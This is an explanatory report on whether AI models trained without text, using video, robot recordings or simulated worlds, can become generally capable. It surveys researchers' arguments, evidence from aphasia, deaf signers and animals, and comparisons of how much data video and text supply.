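# Can AI become generally capable without text? Evidence from video, robot data and simulated worlds

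## What does it mean to train a general model without text?

A machine-learning model uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Today's most general AI models, including those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, learned mainly from text. A text-free model learns from other sources, such as video, recordings of how robots and people move, or practice in a computer-generated world. Its training data include no text, not even captions or written instructions. Researchers disagree about whether such a model could handle as wide a range of tasks as a good chatbot.

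The answer matters to policy because some proposals to halt the training of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) would exempt narrow AI, meaning models that can do only one task or one family of similar tasks. If regulators treat every text-free model as narrow, the exemption is sound only as long as text-free models stay narrow.

Some well-known researchers are betting on world models, which predict how a scene will change, often given an action. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes this move by several scientists, including Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs, and Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to start his own company. Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that a chatbot can't pick up a coffee mug, which requires understanding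 the room's geometry, the hand's motion and the contact with the cup. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) expresses such a model as a probability, p(s′, o′, r | s, a). Given the present state of the world s and an action a, the model assigns a likelihood to each next state s′, next observation o′ and reward r, and none of these variables has to be expressed in words.

### Prediction and reward

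Two methods account for most training, and developers often use one after the other. In the first, training by prediction, engineers hide part of the data, have the model guess it, measure the error and adjust the model's parameters to reduce that error. A language model, for example, receives the start of a passage and predicts what comes next.

The hidden part can also be a piece of a picture. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pairs of video frames 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. They cut each frame of 256 by 256 pixels into 1,024 patches of 8 by 8. The model received the whole first frame and a tenth of the patches from the second, and was trained to predict the rest. Its error was the squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one.

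Suppose the first frame shows a hand holding a cup, and the few visible patches of the second show that part of the cup has moved to the right. A good prediction of the missing patches shows the whole cup moving together and the wall behind it staying still. The first frame shows what things look like and the visible patches of the second show how they moved, so a model that keeps predicting correctly has learned something about what counts as an object, without anyone labeling the cup.

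A model trained to predict raw pixels produces a blur when it has to give a single prediction for unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a video model from Meta, avoids this by predicting an internal summary of the hidden patches of a video instead of their pixels. One network, the encoder, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the lists for the hidden patches. The encoder could eliminate the error by giving every patch the same list, which would make the lists useless. To prevent this, the Meta team took the correct answers from a slowly changing copy of the encoder that the error signal doesn't directly update.

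Reinforcement learning trains a model with reward instead of a hidden answer to recover. The model, called an agent, acts, the environment returns a score, and training makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a family of 3D game worlds from DeepMind. If the goal is to be near a purple sphere, the game returns 1 at each step when the agent is near the sphere and 0 when it isn't. A game lasts 900 steps, about two minutes. Early in training, the agent sometimes reaches the sphere by chance, and the update makes the actions it took on the way more likely. Formally, training increases the expected sum of γᵗrₜ over the 900 steps, where rₜ is the score at step t and γ is a discount that makes later reward count for less.

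### What the data contain

A training example from video is a sequence of frames that shows what happened but not what anyone was trying to do or which commands moved their limbs. The great advantage of video is that it is plentiful. Assran and colleagues used more than a million hours, much of it from YouTube, whereas Aw and colleagues used only 868 hours of first-person footage from 34 young children.

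Sensorimotor data pair what a body sensed with how it moved. In the robot dataset *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), each example is one attempt at a task by a robot arm that a person controls remotely. It records three camera streams, the positions of the arm and gripper, and the control commands 15 times a second. It may also include up to three written instructions that crowd workers added afterwards, which anyone training a model can use or ignore. Such data are slow to gather. For *DROID*, 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to collect 350 hours.

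Recording people directly is much cheaper. Generalist AI, a robotics company, put low-cost wearable devices on people doing physical work and now has over half a million hours of recordings. The first training stage of *GEN-1*, a model the company released in April 2026, used no robot data. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) mentions two other efforts to train robots from people's movements, one with over 20,000 hours of first-person data and one with a million hours of human video. The gap in volume between sensorimotor data and internet video is closing.

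In a simulation, an agent generates its training data by acting. Each step in XLand yields a first-person image, a few body readings (such as whether the agent is holding something), the goal, the action the agent chose and a reward of 0 or 1. A program builds the worlds automatically from rules, a method called procedural generation, and small changes alter what a task demands. If the purple sphere starts out of sight, the agent has to search for it; if it starts on a slope, the agent may have to intercept it as it rolls. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's follow-up, used a version of XLand with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The supply of data is therefore not a constraint, but an agent can learn only the physics and the kinds of goal that the programmers put in.

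### Breadth and speed

"General" is a vague word, but two measures help make it more precise. Breadth is competence across many unrelated tasks, including tasks the model never trained for. Speed of adaptation is how quickly, or with how little experience, the model can learn a new task.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the breadth of a system's abilities. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine with the full range of human abilities. The Google DeepMind team divides that range into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the system many private tasks for each faculty, give the same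 tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education, and calculate the share of those adults it outperforms. The team expects a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people manage.

Such schemes fit text-free models badly. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to receive identical task instructions, but a model trained without text can't follow written ones. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) includes reading and writing in its score, so a text-free model would lose marks however well it reasoned. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues instead that people acquire reading and writing through experience, and that a test of generality should measure the capacity to acquire such skills. This approach seems fairer to text-free models, because we already know they can't read and want to find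 out what else they can do.

Chollet also explains why breadth alone isn't enough. With unlimited training data, developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task they know about, and a chess program that beats every human may be unable to do anything else. Adding more tasks to the test doesn't help if developers can prepare for all of them. He would measure how efficiently a system turns experience into new skill. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, argue for dropping the word "general" altogether because humans are specialists who don't notice their own limits. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind, disagrees, arguing that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The disagreement is mostly about the word, since Goldfeder and colleagues still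 want to emphasize breadth, in the range of tasks a system can learn, along with how long it takes to learn a new one.

The fastest form of adaptation is zero-shot, in which a model does a task without any training or examples for that task. Aw and colleagues' video model can pick out an object zero-shot. The researchers nudge one patch of the object, have the model predict what follows, and mark every pixel that moves with the patch. The model has seen no labeled objects, but the researchers had to invent the procedure, so they deserve some of the credit for the new ability.

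In-context learning is the next fastest. The model adapts to a new task from examples or recent experience while its parameters stay fixed. The agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation* plays an unfamiliar game several times, in trials of 10 to 40 seconds, and keeps its memory when the world resets between trials. It might use the early trials to find out which objects combine and the later ones to apply what it found. On test games, it improved about as quickly as practiced human players. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that a robot model can attempt a new physical task after a single demonstration, with no change to its parameters, although the tasks are short and simple.

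Fine-tuning, which means further training on the new task, is slower still. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data per task to reach success rates of 99% at jobs such as folding boxes, but it had already trained on half a million hours of earlier recordings. Whether GEN-1 is a fast learner depends on whether one counts those earlier hours, as Chollet's definition does.

### General within a domain, or across domains

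A model can handle unforeseen situations within one category of activity and still fail at entirely new tasks in other domains. Chollet calls the first ability broad generalization and the second extreme generalization. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen it walked into would have broad generalization. In 2019, he saw extreme generalization only in humans and perhaps some other animals.

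Most claims of generality for models trained on non-text data concern a single domain. After one round of training, Aw and colleagues' model can estimate motion and depth, separate objects and predict simple physical interactions, which are all visual tasks. Generalist AI calls GEN-1 general-purpose, and its showcase tasks are folding shirts, packing phones and servicing robot vacuums. The XLand agents scored on every test level that a human could solve, including games of capture the flag, which they had never played in training, but their world contained only three colors of object, four shapes and two gadgets. A figure like 10⁴⁰ tasks is a poor measure of breadth when all the tasks take place in the same kind of arena.

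A model that was general across domains could also plan a project, prove a theorem or interpret an experiment. A single domain can still exercise several of Burnell and colleagues' faculties at once. Stooke and colleagues, for example, list memory, logical reasoning and theory of mind (working out what other players know and want) among the demands of their games. But reasoning about where an opponent has hidden a cube is very different from mathematics, and only a test outside the game could show whether skill at one carries over to the other.

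### Four degrees of language exposure

Models described as "trained on video" or "trained on robot data" can differ in how much language their training included. Language here includes speech, captions, code and other formal symbols as well as ordinary text. A laboratory training a robot to wash dishes, for example, could use language to four different degrees.

| Degree | How language enters training | Invented example |
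|---|---|---|
| None | It doesn't | The lab films sinks without sound and deletes every frame that shows print |
| Incidental | Speech or writing occurs inside the recordings | The lab keeps footage in which people chat at the sink and bottle labels face the camera |
| Supplied | Someone adds captions, labels or instructions | A worker types "rinse the blue cup" beneath each clip |
| Inherited | Training starts from a language model | The lab takes a model that has already learned from web text and trains it further on the silent clips |

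Suppose the finished robot is asked to tidy up after a dinner party and sets the cast-iron pan aside because soap would spoil it. If the model inherited exposure to text, it may have learned about cast iron from a cooking website, so the behavior is no evidence that sensorimotor data can produce such knowledge. The same behavior from a model with no exposure to text would be strong evidence. Anyone testing the claim that only language produces generality therefore has to establish the model's degree of exposure to text before looking at its score.

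A dataset's name doesn't show whether a model was trained with text, because the same dataset can be used with or without its written instructions. Assran and colleagues took under 62 hours of the DROID recordings, ignored the instructions, and trained a model that plans a robot arm's movements towards a goal shown in a picture. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a training set drawn from DROID in which each of the 74,604 episodes has at least one instruction.

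A model's exposure to text can also change partway through a project. V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from YouTube videos, including tutorials, so its exposure was incidental. It was also small, because the encoder was trained on the frames without the narration. The Meta team later joined the encoder to a language model and reported a score of 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. That score reflects the combined system, including everything the language model had learned from text.

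Vision-language-action models clearly inherit exposure to text, because engineers build these robot controllers on a model that has already learned from images and text. For example, Physical Intelligence's π0 starts with internet-scale training on images and text before any training on robot data. Generalist AI's models are harder to classify. The company trained GEN-1 from scratch on its own recordings, which appears to rule out inherited exposure, but a model trained from scratch can still receive written instructions during training. IoT Tech News lists language among the inputs to GEN-1.5, so the model's ability to learn from one demonstration can't be attributed to movement data alone.

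XLand is a borderline case. Its agents never read English, but each receives its goal as an encoded logical formula, built from relations such as "near" and "holding" and terms such as "purple sphere". Formal symbols count as language, so the agents are supplied with language, though with a very small vocabulary.

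## Why might general capability require language data?

By late 2026, models trained mainly on language could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, pass professional exams and write software. The robotics researcher Eric Jang writes on his site, evjang, that language models can now do robotics tasks zero-shot, and mentions a company, Robocurve, that is starting to run robots directly on them. Most of these models also learned from images, but no model trained without text has nearly as wide a range of abilities.

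That could be a historical accident, since companies have spent far more on language models than on the alternatives. People who think it isn't give several reasons, which don't depend on each other.

### Text records thinking that people have already done

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, Sergey Levine (2025) asks why models that predict video haven't matched models that predict text. This is puzzling because video shows the physical world directly, while text contains only what people chose to write about it. Levine is a professor at UC Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, the company behind the robot model π0.

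Levine suggests that language models may have acquired their abilities from the output of human minds, by building a crude copy of whatever produced it. They could then skip the harder problem of learning those abilities from experience. Another explanation for their success is that they learn in roughly the way brains do. Scientists tend to trust a simple theory that predicts well, such as Hooke's law for springs. By the same reasoning, a simple learning algorithm that produces mind-like abilities may be close to the mind's own algorithm.

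Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The baker filled 12 trays with 8 rolls each and burned 9, which left 87." To predict the last number reliably, a language model has to do the arithmetic or something equivalent. Its error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the right answer. The error is about 4.6 when p is 0.01 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9, so training directly rewards getting the arithmetic right.

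Now suppose a camera films the baker chalking the same sum on a board. If the frame consists of 1,024 patches, as in Aw and colleagues' video model, the "87" might fill three of them, or 0.3% of the picture. Nearly all the error comes from other things, such as the baker's sleeve and the light on the wall, so a video model can score very well without learning to subtract. If the baker does the sum mentally, the video doesn't record the steps.

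In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Levine similarly told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that when people write text, they leave out most of what doesn't matter to them. A camera pointed out of a window records clouds, water, cars and pedestrians alike, and a model trained on that video could use all its capacity on the physics of the clouds and learn nothing about the pedestrians.

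This is a good explanation of why text got ahead, but it's a weak argument that text is necessary. If language models took a shortcut, a slower route without text may still work. Levine himself thinks robots could take it, because a robot has a job to do and can ignore whatever is irrelevant to that job. He compares a person who watches a year of assorted sports and then learns that they have to play tennis with a person who knows about the tennis from the start, and who therefore gets much more out of the same tapes. Video also contains some evidence of human thinking. Inferring what a mechanic is trying to fix would help a model predict the mechanic's hand movements, even though the footage leaves out the reasoning.

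Copying human text can also limit a model to what people already know. LeCun said in October 2026 that current AI replays knowledge humanity has already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In those two fields, a computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can reward a model for being right instead of for sounding like its sources, and the model can go beyond anything a person has written. Imitation still helps at the start, because reward is useful only when some attempts succeed, and a model that strung symbols together at random would almost never produce a valid proof. A model trained without text would need some other way to reach the point where it occasionally succeeds.

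### One format holds countless tasks

A web page might contain a French sentence followed by its English translation, a chess game, a recipe, or a bug report with the corrected code. Each is a string of symbols, so a developer can train a model on all of them with one objective, without listing the tasks or designing a score for each. The objective is to minimize −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the total error in predicting each symbol xₜ from the ones before it.

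In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of a news article, and OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote a summary. The summaries were poor, but they were an early demonstration that a model could learn to summarize without being trained specifically to do so. GPT-2 had picked up the task because people on the web often type that abbreviation before a short version of something long.

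Once a model has learned enough tasks in one format, it can combine them. In his conversation with Patel, Levine gives the example of a recipe written in the International Phonetic Alphabet, the notation dictionaries use for pronunciation. People use that alphabet for single words and hardly ever for recipes, but a language model can write a recipe in it.

But video is also a single format, and it shows an enormous range of activities. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that text and video are both abundant online and a model can learn from either by predicting what comes next. They see video as an underused counterpart to language. If a single format were enough for general capability, video models should have become general by now.

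The problem seems to be the training objective, which is to predict what comes next. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses why prediction works so much better for words than for video. A language model can handle uncertainty about the next word by giving every word in its vocabulary a probability, because the vocabulary is finite and fairly small. A color frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three color channels, has about 10⁴⁷³⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, far too many for any model to list a probability for each.

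LeCun's remedy is to predict an internal summary of the scene, as V-JEPA 2 does. Diffusion models, which power many video generators, offer another. Engineers add noise to real footage and train the network to remove a little of it at a time. The network can then turn pure noise into one plausible video without listing the alternatives. This removes the blur but not the problem Levine illustrates with clouds, because the model still has to devote computation to details nobody cares about.

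In *From Words to Worlds* (2025), Fei-Fei Li accepts that world models do not yet have a training objective as simple and universal as next-word prediction, and lists finding one as a research goal for World Labs. This reason for favoring language is therefore strong today but could weaken quickly, because one good objective for video would remove most of it. Part of it would remain, because video rarely shows a problem in one frame and its answer in the next. The clearest exceptions are recordings of lectures and computer screens, which contain a lot of writing.

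### Words name things that no camera records

Text constantly mentions things that a camera can't film, such as inflation, a prime number, a promise, last year's drought or what would have happened if a collapsed bridge had held. A model has to keep track of these things to predict what people write next.

Text also describes events that are best not learned about firsthand. Levine gives the example of a sign warning of a slippery floor. A language model can reasonably describe what happens to someone who walks past the sign too fast, even though it has no experience of falling. Levine told Patel that five years earlier, roboticists had basically no idea how to give a robot this kind of common sense.

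LeCun replies that a learner can invent abstractions if they improve its predictions. His example in *Learning Abstractions* is planets that appear to move backwards across the sky. Their paths are very hard to predict if one assumes that the Earth stands still, and much easier if one assumes that it orbits the Sun too. Similarly, the gas law PV = nRT can be used to predict pressure from temperature without knowing the position of every molecule. A network trained to predict well might arrive at concepts like these without anyone naming them.

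A network might find these abstractions by watching the sky, but the examples come from the history of science, and the people who found the abstractions had centuries of written records and mathematical notation. The examples show that good abstractions make prediction easier, but not that a network would find them.

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) summarizes before examining video models, neural networks' internal representations converge on one shared statistical model of reality as the networks grow and learn from more varied data and tasks. If so, a large enough video model would represent the world much as a language model does, without needing text.

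Researchers test for convergence by giving a collection of photos to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then checking whether the two models treat the same items as close neighbors. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds a weakness in this method. In a small collection with only two cars, both models may pick the second car as the first one's nearest neighbor. In a large collection, the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car in a different pose. Both choices are sensible, but the models no longer agree. Their agreement may therefore not extend much beyond broad categories. Even perfect agreement about photographs wouldn't show that the models represent inflation or prime numbers in the same way, because the test covers only things that can be photographed.

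Of the arguments that language is necessary, this one is the hardest to answer, but it is also the most limited. It applies to subjects such as law, economics and higher mathematics, where most of what matters is invisible. It gives no reason to doubt that a text-free model could master physical skills, navigation or predicting how people and animals move.

### Language lets a user ask for something new

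Levine told Patel he would like to ask a household robot to have dinner ready at six, do the laundry on Saturdays, and check in every Monday about the shopping. A person can say this in ten seconds, but it would be very hard to convey with pictures, because a picture can't show that something should happen every Monday.

People can give tasks to text-free models in other ways. Assran and colleagues gave their robot planner a photo of the desired result, Generalist AI reports that GEN-1.5 can work from one demonstration, and a programmer can write a reward function. But a photo can't express a condition ("if the baby is asleep, don't vacuum") or a prohibition. A reward function requires a programmer, who in effect translates the request into code, and the model then needs a lot of practice to learn the task.

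How people communicate with a model is different from what the model can do. A crow can't follow instructions in English, but that doesn't make it unintelligent. Engineers can also add language after a model has learned from video, as the Meta team did with V-JEPA 2.

Instructions also give a robot information it can learn from. While working on π0.5, a successor to π0, Levine's team found that once the robot was competent enough, they could improve it by standing next to it and telling it what to do, such as "pick up the cup" and then "put the cup in the sink." The instructions divided one long activity into named steps, and a model that knows the steps can rearrange them. A text-free model would have to discover where one step ends and the next begins.

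### The case for learning from the physical world

LeCun denies that text alone will ever produce human-level AI, and he cites what AI still can't do. *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (The Next Web, 2026) reports him as saying that there are no fully self-driving cars or domestic robots, and that no machine can match a house cat. In *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026), he compares AI that proves theorems with robots that struggle with chores a 10-year-old can do untrained. He also often points out that a four-year-old has taken in about as much raw data through their eyes as all the text on the internet contains.

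LeCun thinks language models don't plan in the right way. With a world model, a robot could start from the present state, imagine a sequence of actions, predict the state each action leads to, compare the final state with the goal and adjust the sequence until the two match. It could then handle a situation it had never met. A pure language model produces one word after another with no such search. Some systems generate many answers and have a second network pick the best, which LeCun calls a very primitive form of search, though it has worked well enough to prove theorems.

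Another possible explanation for the robots' failures is that physical skills are hard for AI and robots have little data to learn them from. Roboticists have long known Moravec's paradox, that things people find effortless, such as seeing and grasping, are harder for AI than chess and calculus. Levine told Patel that his company's robot recordings were one to two orders of magnitude smaller than the datasets used to train models on images and text together. If the shortage of data is the main problem, a language model with more robot practice might do the chores well, and the results Jang describes are some evidence for this.

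Even if LeCun is right that text alone isn't enough, a model might still need text. His claim that it can do without text is a separate one. In *Learning Abstractions*, he says that he worked on video for years because "if we can do video, we can do everything", but he also admits that learning from video has proved much harder than learning from text. So far this is a research bet, and its best-known product, V-JEPA 2, is a model of physical scenes.

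In *From Words to Worlds*, Li calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and argues that human thought is built on spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive and act in three dimensions. She notes that many scientists think a loop of perceiving and acting drove the evolution of intelligence long before anyone spoke. In November 2025, she wrote that the best models still did little better than chance when estimating distances and sizes, and that AI-generated videos often lost coherence after a few seconds.

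Yet Li's approach includes language. Her world models are meant to accept text instructions alongside images, gestures and actions, and her company's product, Marble, builds 3D scenes from text prompts as well as pictures. Li wants to add what language models lack, but she credits them with "an extraordinary command of concepts, vocabulary, and reasoning" in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026).

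Li's example of Eratosthenes measuring the Earth's circumference shows the power of spatial thinking, but his method also depended on language. He used the angle of a shadow in Alexandria at the moment when the Sun cast no shadow in Syene. Since he could be in only one of the two cities at that moment, he had to learn about the other from somebody's report. He also needed a figure for the distance between them.

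The embodiment argument goes further than LeCun's or Li's. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that intelligence has to grow out of acting in an environment, and that engineers can't get it by combining separate models of text, images and movement. He starts with an experiment in which researchers trained a network on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They found that they could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, which suggested that it had learned a model of the game from symbols alone. Spiegel replies that Othello is made of symbols anyway, so people can play it with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way.

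He also doubts that the network understood the board. It learned some shortcuts, such as treating square B4 as empty if B4 hadn't come before A4 in the list of moves, a rule that fails in some games. He suspects that language models work the same way on a vast scale. They could learn that "the fridge is in the apple" is a bad sentence from patterns in how people use the two nouns, without learning anything about size.

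Spiegel wrote this in 2025, and his suspicion is harder to maintain now that language-trained models prove theorems nobody had proved before. His worry about shortcuts also applies to every model trained by prediction, including video models. A network can learn that cups usually stay on tables without learning why. If he is right, training on video isn't enough either, and general capability without text would have to come from agents that act, in robots or in simulated worlds. He also reports finding that agents that classified images began to use abstract symbols when they had to communicate, so text-free training might produce something like language as a by-product.

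### What minds without language can do

The best evidence that thinking doesn't require language comes from people who have lost the ability to use it. Global aphasia, usually the result of a large stroke in the left half of the brain, leaves a person almost unable to speak or to understand speech and writing. *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather Than Thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies showing that some people with this condition can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, reason about causes and work out what somebody else believes. Consistent with this, brain scans of healthy people show that the regions that respond to sentences are largely inactive during arithmetic and logic puzzles.

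An earlier study, *Agrammatic but Numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005), tested three men with severe aphasia. They couldn't reliably tell who did what in a sentence such as "The man killed the lion", but they could do subtractions in which the order of the numbers matters, and sums with brackets.

These stroke patients show that a mind can reason without using language at the time, but not that it could have learned to reason without language. All of them had spoken for decades before their strokes and had learned arithmetic through words. The sums in Varley and colleagues' tests were also written in formal symbols. The finding is relevant to how a model might work once trained, but the dispute about text-free models is about training.

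Infants are a better comparison in that respect. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun describes how babies discover gravity. Most six-month-olds haven't worked out that unsupported objects fall, and most ten-month-olds have. In between, they sit in high chairs and repeatedly throw their toys on the floor, and a helium balloon fascinates them because it breaks the rule they have just learned. However, infants do have some incidental exposure to language, since they hear speech from before birth.

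The closest human equivalent of a text-free model is a deaf person who grows up without a sign language. In Nicaragua, some deaf adults have never learned one and communicate with their families through gestures they invented. They hold jobs, use money and make friends. In *Number Without a Language Model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011) asked several of them to show how many objects they saw. They were accurate up to three, but above that the number of fingers they held up was often only approximately right.

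In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) studied deaf Nicaraguans who had learned an early form of the country's new sign language that had few signs for mental states. These adults did worse than younger signers at predicting what a person with a mistaken belief would do. Two years later, they had learned more signs for thinking and knowing, and their scores had risen. The results fit the argument that words help most with things nobody can see, such as exact numbers and other people's beliefs. They partly conflict with the aphasia findings, probably because language matters for acquiring these abilities and much less for using them afterwards.

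Some animals can plan, though none has human language. Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) found that several New Caledonian crows could use one tool to get a second, then use the second to reach food, even though the stages were out of sight of one another. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering*, found that ravens picked out a tool and kept it for a box they expected to see again, even 17 hours later. Critics have replied that simple learning from reward could account for the ravens' choices. This dispute matters for animal psychology but not much for this report, since an AI that behaved like a raven would be useful whatever the explanation.

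### What evolution and culture supplied

Unlike a neural network, none of these minds started from scratch. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the brain as the product of nested loops of optimization, with evolution as the outermost. A newborn crow already has a nervous system that hundreds of millions of years of selection have shaped for seeing, moving and learning. Comparing the crow's few months of experience with a network's training data therefore leaves out most of the crow's training.

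Evolution doesn't clearly help the case for language, though. For nearly all of its history it worked without words, by selecting animals that perceived and acted well, so it is the best existing proof that text-free optimization can build a flexible learner, given enough time. Evolution also can't have stored much detailed knowledge in the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, far less than the parameters of a large language model. Most of what evolution passes on must therefore be a way of learning. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to find an equally good one by machine.

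Culture is a bigger obstacle. People have spent hundreds of thousands of years refining concepts and passing them on through language, as Spiegel observes, and language models train on the results. No one has ever worked out calculus alone just by watching things move. Newton and Leibniz built on algebra, which already had a long written history. Without language, humans are very capable animals with good physical sense, but the Nicaraguan adults suggest that they may not even be able to count exactly.

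Evidence from animal and human minds supports the idea that a model trained without text could plan, use tools and cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. It gives little support to the idea that such a model could do mathematics or science. An AI wouldn't face quite the same limits as a person, because it could practice for thousands of simulated years and pass on everything it learned by copying its parameters to its successors. It might also invent its own notation. But this is speculation, and studies of animals and people can't confirm it.

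### What experiments could show

The cleanest experiment would train two models with the same design, the same video and the same amount of computation, but give captions to only one. Researchers would then test both on problems that contain no words. A comparison at a single model size wouldn't reveal much, because text may just be a quicker way to the same result, so they would need to measure how the gap changes as the models grow.

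| Experiment | Expected result if generality needs language | Expected result if the physical world is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Train twins with and without captions at several sizes | The gap widens, above all on abstract problems | The gap shrinks |
| Remove all speech and writing from the recordings | Abilities outside physical tasks largely disappear | Little changes |
| Move a text-free model from household video to number puzzles | It fails, however much video it has seen | It learns them with modest practice |
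| Give a language-trained model an unfamiliar physical job | It copes once it has some robot data | It keeps failing in ways that a world model doesn't |

If Levine is right that purpose makes video informative, a robot that has to get things done should learn more from the same footage than a model that only watches it, even without any words. Vincent Sitzmann, who leads a research group at MIT, expects something more ambitious, though not for decades. In MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, he imagines loading a trained AI onto a robot it has never seen and having it work out its surroundings and its own body.

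Failures of text-free models will be hard to interpret. LeCun can blame the training objective, and he may be right, since nobody has settled on a good one. Success at stacking blocks or driving won't resolve the disagreement either, because people who think general capability requires language data can answer that they never doubted a text-free model could do these things. Minds would change if a text-free model succeeded at something abstract, or if a long series of larger and better text-free models improved at everything except abstract tasks.

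## How much can video teach compared with text?

LeCun's claim that a four-year-old has taken in as much data as all the text on the internet comes from a short multiplication. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his assumptions. The child has been awake for 16,000 hours, about 11 hours a day, and the optic nerve carries about one megabyte per second:

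16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10⁶ bytes per second ≈ 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes

LeCun rounds this to 10¹⁴ bytes. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* puts the text at 30 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). At about three bytes each, that is also roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, so the child and the language model take in about the same amount of data.

In an older version of LeCun's calculation, the child had seen about 50 times as much data as the language model. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records that he assumed a million nerve fibers per eye, each carrying 10 bytes per second, and 10¹³ tokens of text at two bytes each. The text estimate has since grown fivefold, and the assumed rate for the eyes has fallen by a factor of 10 to 20. The table keeps the text at 10¹⁴ bytes and changes only the rate for the eyes.

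| Assumed rate for both eyes | Bytes in 16,000 hours | Child's data divided by text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 megabytes per second | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 0.12 |
| 2 megabytes per second | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 |
| 20 megabytes per second | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 12 |

Measurements in animals support the middle row. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reviews recordings from the cells whose fibers make up the optic nerve. Two groups of these cells in guinea pigs averaged 13 and 21 bits per second per cell, and cells in rabbits watching flashes of light carried about 2 to 3. If human cells are similar, two million of them would carry 0.5 to 5 megabytes per second.

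The answer also depends on where in the visual system one measures the data. According to *The restless brain*, about 10¹⁰ bits per second reach the retina, 10⁶ leave it and 10⁴ arrive at the input layer of the visual cortex. Measured at the retina, the child receives about 700 times as much data as the language model, but measured at the cortex, the child receives less than a thousandth as much as the model.

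When the child's total seemed to be 50 times larger, the comparison supported LeCun's view that text alone isn't enough, because text looked too scarce. If the totals are equal, the comparison no longer supports him on quantity, and the argument has to be about what the bytes contain. A better argument from quantity is that far more video is available. Nearly all public text amounts to 10¹⁴ bytes, while TeamDay equates the same amount of video with half an hour of YouTube uploads.

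### Bytes, bits and useful information

If a camera on a tripod films a parked car for two hours instead of one, the raw bytes double but the compressed size hardly changes, because each frame is nearly identical to the one before. If a tree beside the car starts to move in the wind, the compressed size jumps because nobody can predict where every leaf will go, but a model has little more to learn. Somebody opening the car door adds few bits, but a model could learn from it that doors swing on hinges, which would help it with other doors.

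Raw bytes measure storage, and compressed bits measure what remains after removing everything predictable. Neither measures how much a model can learn and reuse.

In *An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos*, Rajasegaran, Radosavovic and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models called Toto to predict video piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words. An encoder first turned each 128-by-128-pixel frame into 256 codes from a list of about 8,000, which reduced the frame from 49,152 bytes to about 416 but lost some detail. Text compresses much less. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on text and images. It needed an average of 3.7 bits to encode each text token, about a sixth of LeCun's three bytes.

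Even after the encoding, much of the video was repetitive. In a supplement to the Toto study, Rajasegaran (2025) reports that prediction error was higher for the first frame of a clip than for later frames, and suggests that the easy later predictions hinder learning. According to Le's notes, LeCun argues that a model learning by prediction needs redundancy. Both views are partly right. Data with no redundancy would be unpredictable noise, but a model that can do well by copying the previous frame gains little by learning anything else.

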